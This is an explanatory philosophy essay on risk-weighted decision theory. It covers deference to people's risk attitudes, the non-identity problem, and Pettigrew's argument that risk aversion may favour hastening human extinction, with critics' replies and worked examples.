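Yet in every row the two policies give out the same pair of benefits. They differ only in the first two rows, where Ann and Bob swap places. An impartial policy-maker, who doesn't care who gets which benefit, should find the policies equally good. If the first policy also imposed a burden on a third party, it would be hard to justify that burden to them.

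Four principles therefore clash:

- People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
- Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that Buchak's theory allows.
- If everyone affected has more to gain from one policy than from another, the first policy is better.
- If two policies are equally likely to hand out each pattern of benefits, an impartial policy-maker should be indifferent between them.

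Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to reject the claim that people's preferences about risk reflect their best interest. Ann and Bob could still be rational, since a rational person may prefer something other than what is best for them. This response is also compatible with ex-ante Pareto, which Kowalczyk needs for his argument about the suitcases.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that someone could revise the principle about impartiality instead. Perhaps an impartial policy-maker need only be indifferent between policies that offer the same pattern of *prospects*, whoever gets them. Ann and Bob's policies don't, because only the first gives anyone a certain benefit. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find both kinds of impartiality plausible, so a defender of deference can avoid the conflict this way. But the defender must then call one policy better than the other even though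 both give out exactly the same benefits whatever happens.

One can also reject the theory that allows the preferences. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, in *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), object that it violates *Betweenness*, the rule that if you are indifferent between two options, you should be just as happy to have one of them picked at random. For example, with r(x) = x², a guaranteed 2.5 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing are both worth 2.5. If you toss another coin to decide which you get, the combined gamble is worth only about 1.9. Bottomley and Williamson don't return to ordinary expected utility, which they consider too restrictive.

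### Hikers, patients and raffle tickets

Deferring to people's risk attitudes doesn't by itself require favouring cautious attitudes. Buchak admits that it seems unprincipled to give more weight to the complaint that you took too much risk than to the complaint that you took too little. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that one could instead average the reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only if it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude. The remaining reason for favouring cautious attitudes is that doing so seems to fit our intuitions about particular cases.

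Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader cannot consult the others before deciding whether to attempt a dangerous section, and if she falls, they all fall. Everyone agrees about the odds, the value of reaching the summit and how bad an injury would be. But three are cautious enough to want to descend, while five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend.

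Kowalczyk and Venkatesh expect many readers to agree, but they think a more natural explanation is a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. They compare the two explanations in two more cases:

- **A medical procedure.** A patient has agreed to a risky procedure that is beneficial in expectation, but the doctor doesn't know the patient's risk attitude. Going ahead seems permissible because the patient consented. Pettigrew's view seems to forbid it, since the patient might well be risk-averse.
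- **A raffle ticket.** It seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its equivalent in cash. The gift can't harm them, though they might be risk-averse.

Pettigrew can allow the raffle ticket because he restricts his principle to choices that could harm someone. He supports the restriction with an example in which you choose a holiday for yourself and a cautious companion. Budapest will be very good, while Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, and he thinks you do nothing wrong if you choose Bucharest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that it is more natural to appeal to harm directly.

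The medical case is a weaker objection to Pettigrew than it looks, because a patient who understands the odds and agrees has shown a willingness to take this risk, and Pettigrew could count that as evidence of the patient's attitude. The rival duty also needs limits, because nearly every public policy exposes some people to risks they haven't accepted. Pettigrew can explain why a government may build nuclear power stations over the objections of very cautious citizens, because he gives their attitudes extra weight, but not enough to outweigh those of the vast majority.

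Kowalczyk and Venkatesh only need the duty to explain the intuitions at least as well as Pettigrew's view does, and they don't claim that it exists. In the version of his paper published in *The Monist*, Pettigrew replaces the hikers with guests at an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic. The host can pay for air filters or better food. The appeal to consent works there too, if the guests haven't agreed to the extra risk of infection.

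### Choices that decide who will exist

The second step of the argument extends deference to future people, and so faces the *non-identity problem*. Most people think we can fail future generations. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) cite an Ipsos poll in which only 13% disagreed that we will be failing them if we don't act now on climate change. But large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live with a bad policy's results may never have existed under a better one. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

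Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can change which risk attitudes people have. In the example Earlier or Later, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The first child is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up risk-averse. The second will certainly have a merely satisfied life, and will grow up risk-seeking.

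Suppose a very happy life scores 10, a satisfied one 5 and a very unhappy one 0. Suppose also that the timid child has r(x) = x² and the bold child has r(x) = √x.

| Option | Value by the timid child's attitude | Value by the bold child's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier (timid child) | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Later (bold child) | 5 | 5 |

The attitude that counts is that of the child you have, so whatever you do, you should have done something else. If you have the timid child, then by that child's attitude you should have waited. If you wait and have the bold child, then by that child's attitude you should have had a child earlier.

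A rule like this can't guide you, because you would need to know what you will choose before working out what to choose. It also makes wrongdoing unavoidable. And it forbids having a child who is certain to have a satisfied life, just because that child will like risk.

Philosophers have discussed similar puzzles about changes in one person's preferences. In a case from Pettigrew's earlier work, writing a great novel would satisfy you but raise your literary standards until you wished you had never written it. If you didn't write it, you would be unsatisfied and wish you had. Krister Bykvist proposes judging each possible life only by the desires you would have if you led it. For the two children, that means judging each child's prospect by that child's own attitude. The satisfied life then scores 5 against 2.5, so with these numbers you should wait.

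The City or Suburb case is a problem for this solution. The child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever you live, but will grow up risk-averse in the quiet suburb and risk-seeking in the hectic city centre. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, so each outcome is better by 1 there.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Value by the timid child's attitude | Value by the bold child's attitude |
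|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb (timid child) | 11 or 1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| City centre (bold child) | 10 or 0 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

Either attitude favours the suburb if you apply it to both options. But if you judge each option by the attitude it creates, you compare 3.5 with 7.1 and have to move to the city centre, where the child has the same chances of slightly worse outcomes. Changing your risk attitude from option to option is also irrational under Buchak's theory.

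Pettigrew anticipated part of the difficulty. He holds that if you would reject a risky option for each possible population considered alone, you should also reject it when you don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles return even if every possible population is risk-averse, as long as some are more risk-averse than others. The example supports this, since the city centre still scores higher, by 3.54 to 3.5, if the city child has the mildly cautious r(x) = x^1.5.

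However, Pettigrew doesn't have to judge each option by its own attitudes. In the August 2022 version of his paper, he proposes combining the attitudes of all the possible populations into one, taking account of how likely each population is and leaning towards caution. Applying one attitude to both options always favours the suburb. Earlier or Later is harder for him, because the likelihood of each child depends on what you will choose. The more confident you are that you will have the timid child, the stronger the case for waiting, which should make you less confident.

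Buchak has a simpler answer. When we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, her default is to assume the same cautious attitude for every option, so neither puzzle arises. This doesn't help the parent in these examples, who knows how each child would turn out, but that matters little for a view about climate policy. Against this version of the second step, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have to rely on their objection that favouring caution is unprincipled.

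### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen raises a problem that would remain even if everyone, present and future, had the same risk attitude. You could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does, or you could apply the function to each person's own prospect and then add up the results. The order makes no difference with a fixed population and ordinary expected utility, but it can with a risk-averse function. Ann and Bob's policies have the same total in every row, but adding up their personal values gives 1.001 for the first policy and 0.9814 for the second.

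Using a similar case, Mogensen argues that respecting people's risk attitudes requires starting with each person's own prospect, because that leads to the policy they all want. But consequentialists can't do this, since it means strictly preferring a policy whose outcome is no better than the alternative's, whatever happens. This matters because Pettigrew's argument addresses total utilitarians, who are consequentialists that want the greatest total welfare.

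Starting with each person's prospect also doesn't work when it is uncertain who will exist. Someone who exists in only some outcomes has no welfare level in the others, so the formula can't value their prospect. Counting only the people who are certain to exist would make their attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future. Some philosophers assign non-existence a welfare level of zero, but Mogensen finds this as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature.

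Another repair is to group the outcomes by who exists in them. For each possible population, you value each member's prospect assuming that population exists, and add up the results. You then apply the risk function across the populations. Mogensen answers with an example he credits to Williamson. There are three equally likely states, everyone has r(x) = x², and a dash means the person doesn't exist.

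| State | Gamble G: Afryea, Beom-seok, Csaba | Gamble H: Afryea, Beom-seok, Csaba |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, –, 0 | 4, –, 0 |
| 2 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 10, – | 0, 10, 1 |

H is the same as G, except that in state 3 Csaba exists and has a life worth living. In G, each state has a different population. Its totals are 4, 10 and 10, so it is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67.

In H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so you have to treat them as one. Given that population, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 per person, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. The total is 5.25, so H is worth only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding a good life makes the gamble look much worse only because it changes which states are grouped together.

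Mogensen says he knows of no acceptable principle, but he doesn't claim that there can't be one. Still, his objection applies to Buchak's cautious default, which the two child cases do little to challenge. Pettigrew can avoid the objection by considering only totals, if he can explain how this respects the people affected.

### Justifying an attitude instead of a choice

Pettigrew tried to explain this in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to a draft of Mogensen's paper. He argues that we must mainly justify to people the risk attitude we use, not the choice that results.

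He begins with disagreement about probabilities. One option produces a total welfare of 2 for certain, and another produces 5 if a stock index rises and 0 if it doesn't. Asa puts the chance of a rise at 50%, which gives the gamble an expected total welfare of 2.5. Bea puts it at 25%, which gives 1.25. Both are reasonable and have the same evidence. Wanting the greatest total welfare doesn't settle which probability to use, so a utilitarian can look for one that is justifiable to them both and still value only welfare. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of risk attitudes.

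This can still lead to a choice that nobody affected wants. Suppose the safe option gives Asa and Bea 2 each, while the gamble gives 5 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on the index. If both are risk-averse enough, both prefer the safe option. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, compared with 4 for the safe option, so a total utilitarian will take it. Pettigrew would tell Asa and Bea that they were solving a different problem, since each was considering only her own welfare.

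Mogensen has two answers. First, if the only moral reasons come from promoting good outcomes, and that aim doesn't favour any particular attitude to risk, then a consequentialist has no obligation to use other people's. Second, in cases like Ann and Bob's, total welfare is the same whichever policy you choose, so every risk attitude allows either choice. You couldn't defend choosing the policy they both like less by telling them that you used their attitude. The second answer is more damaging, because in such cases Pettigrew can't point to any extra welfare that would justify overruling Ann and Bob.

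Pettigrew's reply helps him against Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's opening dilemma, since it offers a reason to consult people's risk attitudes whether or not those attitudes express their interests. It helps less with Earlier or Later, where each option creates a different child to whom you would have to justify yourself. Few papers have taken up the dispute since. PhilArchive records one citation each for Mogensen's paper and for Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's. Its list of works citing Buchak's climate paper includes no answer to the child cases from Buchak or Pettigrew.

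## Does aversion to risk favour human extinction?

Someone who need not defer to other people's risk attitudes might still be cautious themselves, so Pettigrew gives two versions of his argument. In the stronger version, everyone should use a cautious attitude drawn from those of all the people affected. In the weaker version, each of us uses our own attitude, and only those who are at least moderately risk-averse should work to hasten extinction. Objections to deference don't affect the weaker version, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also need to challenge the inference from caution to hastening extinction.

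### A gamble on the human future

Pettigrew challenges *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make it a good one. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility that even a tiny increase in the chance of a vast, happy future is worth more than anything the same money could do for people alive today. Pettigrew accepts their account of which outcomes are good, and for simplicity he measures goodness by total human pleasure minus pain. He disputes their rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain.

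He imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which tries to bring humanity to a peaceful and painless end. The Fund would lower the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the Foundation would raise it by the same amount. The chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. A year of extraordinarily happy human life counts as 1 unit of value.

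| Future | Value | Probability if she does nothing | Weight if r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

In both extreme futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. Nearly all of them flourish in one future and suffer without relief in the other.

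Donating to the Fund has much higher expected utility, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The donation adds about a billion very happy years of life in expectation, while saving a hundred young children for certain would add about 7,000 years of less happy life.

The last column reverses the result. The happy future's weight is its probability raised to the power 1.5, which makes a small probability much smaller. The miserable future's weight is 1 − (1 − 1/10⁷)^1.5, about one and a half times its probability. Misery therefore counts nearly five times as much as happiness. Since the Fund makes both futures slightly more likely, it ranks last and the Quiet End Foundation ranks first.

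This doesn't require extreme caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would consider a coin toss between seeing 100 new species and seeing none as good as seeing about 35 for certain. With the numbers in the table, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.41.

Pettigrew then varies his assumptions. The ranking stays the same whatever the starting probability of extinction, and whether the donation changes it by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100. It depends more on how good the happy future would be. Great art and science might add value to that future, with no comparable harm in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, the Fund ranks first if such goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, but with 1.6 they would have to multiply it by about 8.

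One could also say that human existence is good in itself, even in the miserable future. Pettigrew thinks we value human existence for what people might do with it, and in the miserable future they never do those things. He gives a similar answer to the arguments that people want humanity to survive and that we owe its survival to earlier generations who worked for it. He thinks both groups want, or wanted, humanity to continue in a good way.

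Pettigrew is agnostic about which conclusion to draw from the result. He doesn't conclude that anyone should donate to the Quiet End Foundation, and many readers will instead take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value or the consequentialism behind it.

### Reducing the chance of misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh first reply that extinction is a roundabout way to avoid a miserable future. One could instead work on the threats that would make it miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or the persistence of factory farming, war and poverty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each approach cuts the chance of a long miserable future from 20% to 15%.

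| Future | Do nothing | Hasten extinction | Reduce threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Middling | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Extinction | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Long and miserable | 20% | 15% | 15% |

Both approaches give an 85% chance of avoiding misery. But reducing the threats gives a 75% chance of a future that is at least middling, compared with 70%, and a 32% chance of the best one, compared with 30%. In Buchak's theory, a risk attitude acts only on the probabilities of getting a future at least as good as a given one, and a higher probability always scores higher. So reducing the threats is better on every risk attitude, however cautious. The table even understates the case against hastening extinction, because it takes the extra five points entirely from the miserable future, while in Pettigrew's model hastening extinction also makes the good futures less likely.

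This follows logically, given that a middling future is better than extinction. It is an empirical question whether a donor could reduce the chance of misery by the same amount by working on the threats. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh judge this approach more feasible and add that it would probably also benefit people alive today.

Pettigrew's own numbers support their argument. The Quiet End Foundation reduces every other future's probability by about one part in 100,000. The long miserable future starts at 1 in 10 million, so its probability falls by only one in a trillion. A charity that worked against totalitarianism would need to reduce that probability by no more than this to be the better choice. Pettigrew considers donations that improve the quality of the future, but he attaches the same improvement to both of his charities, so his donor can never improve the future without also changing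 the chance of extinction.

The bar would be higher on other assumptions. The first version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), used a different model, in which the Foundation takes equal amounts of probability from the happy, middling and miserable futures. In that model, a donation cuts the chance of a long miserable future by a fifth, from 1 in a billion to 0.8 in a billion. Few charities could match that, though it is hard to see why a small donation towards extinction would be so effective against misery in particular.

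Differences this small raise a further problem, which Kowalczyk discusses in *Saving Fanaticism*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. He argues that a tiny chance of saving enough people is better than saving a few for certain. But suppose an expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain, even if the principle is true. Kowalczyk doesn't apply this point to Pettigrew's argument, but nobody can estimate the chances of a billion-year future to within one in a trillion.

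### Whether extinction could come quietly

A defender of extinction might answer that threats such as totalitarianism can always return, while extinction removes them for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore also reply that trying to hasten extinction would probably make a miserable future *more* likely.

The Quiet End Foundation is peaceful only because Pettigrew stipulates that it is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think humanity is unlikely to die out by choice, because most people want children or at least sex. They point out that Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail because success would require everyone to comply. Some writers add that if most people stopped having children, groups with high birth rates would eventually reverse the decline, although others dispute this.

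The remaining routes to extinction are involuntary, and any of them could fall short and leave survivors in a damaged world, with fewer resources and less ability to cooperate. In the table, raising the probability of the extinction row would therefore also raise the probability of the row below it. This is why Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call the idea of hastening extinction dangerous as well as counterintuitive.

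They mention AI only here, saying that advanced AI might cause human extinction and that, even if it doesn't, it might disempower humanity. They don't estimate how likely either outcome is. *Saving Fanaticism* opens with the value of reducing extinction risk but doesn't mention AI.

Unlike the first reply, the second is entirely empirical. It would fail if there were a reliable and painless way to cause extinction. But it doesn't need to show that a failed attempt would probably end in lasting misery. In Pettigrew's later model, where the Foundation's benefit is a reduction of one in a trillion, a side effect of the same size would cancel that benefit.

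Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that, for all they have said, extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they argue that we have others.

The two replies also don't justify the longtermist's usual priority of preventing extinction. For a sufficiently cautious donor, preventing extinction without doing much to improve the future still ranks below doing nothing. The replies imply that this donor should instead fund work to prevent tyranny, war and other sources of misery, which is a large change for anyone who now spends money on keeping humanity alive.

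### Doom Twice or Once?

There are also reasons to delay extinction, even for someone who expects to choose it eventually. With more time, humanity could learn how good its future is likely to be, and it might gain the ability to prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find that Buchak's theory can undermine both reasons. Philosophers already knew that the theory sometimes tells people to refuse free information, but the example involving a useful ability is new.

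In one example, there are two planets, ours and a nearby one. There is a 70% chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia and a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia. We can become extinct now, or we can wait to see whether we develop the technology to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation from arising there. There is a 50% chance that we will develop it. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0, and the total value is the sum of the two planets' values.

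With r(x) = x², the utopia gets a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 and the dystopia gets the remaining 0.51. This makes the gamble on any planet slightly worse than refusing it.

| Choice | Possible totals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extinguish both planets | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Become extinct now | 100 (70%) or −100 (30%) | −2 |
| Preserve both planets | 200 (70%) or −200 (30%) | −4 |
| Become extinct later | 100 (35%), 0 (50%) or −100 (15%) | −15.5 |

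The first and third rows are there for comparison, since we can't yet reach the other planet and won't choose to preserve our own. The choice is between the other two. If we become extinct now, the other planet takes the gamble alone:

0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2

If we wait and the technology works, we use it and both planets end up extinct. If it doesn't work, we become extinct anyway and the other planet takes its gamble. The score is:

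0.35² × 100 + (0.85² − 0.35²) × 0 + (1 − 0.85²) × (−100) = 12.25 + 0 − 27.75 = −15.5

So, on this theory, it is better to become extinct now. This is strange, because we want to prevent the gamble on the other planet, and waiting gives us an even chance of doing so. Waiting would score 0 if the technology were certain to work and −2 if it were certain to fail, yet an even chance of each scores far below both. The theory violates Betweenness for the same reason.

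This happens because the theory weights outcomes by their rank as well as their probability. Waiting halves the probability of both the best outcome, from 70% to 35%, and the worst, from 30% to 15%. But the best outcome's weight falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, while the worst outcome's weight falls by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. The lost weight shifts to the new middle outcome, in which both planets are extinct, and much more of it comes from the utopia than from the dystopia.

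The effect holds only if caution is moderate. With r(x) = x⁴, extinction now scores −52.0 and waiting scores −46.3, so a very cautious person would wait.

Buchak defends refusing free information on the grounds that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this defence doesn't apply to their example, because a new option can't mislead anyone. They leave open whether that is a strong reason to abandon the theory. If someone keeps the theory, the example strengthens the case for early extinction by removing a reason to wait.

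They also use the example to separate two easily confused motives, preventing great suffering and avoiding great risks. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that if we really took in all the suffering in the world and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet and others like it. Someone who wants above all to prevent great suffering has a reason to wait, since waiting cuts the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30% to 15%. Someone who wants to avoid great risks, and weighs them with r(x) = x², would choose immediate extinction, which leaves that chance at 30%.
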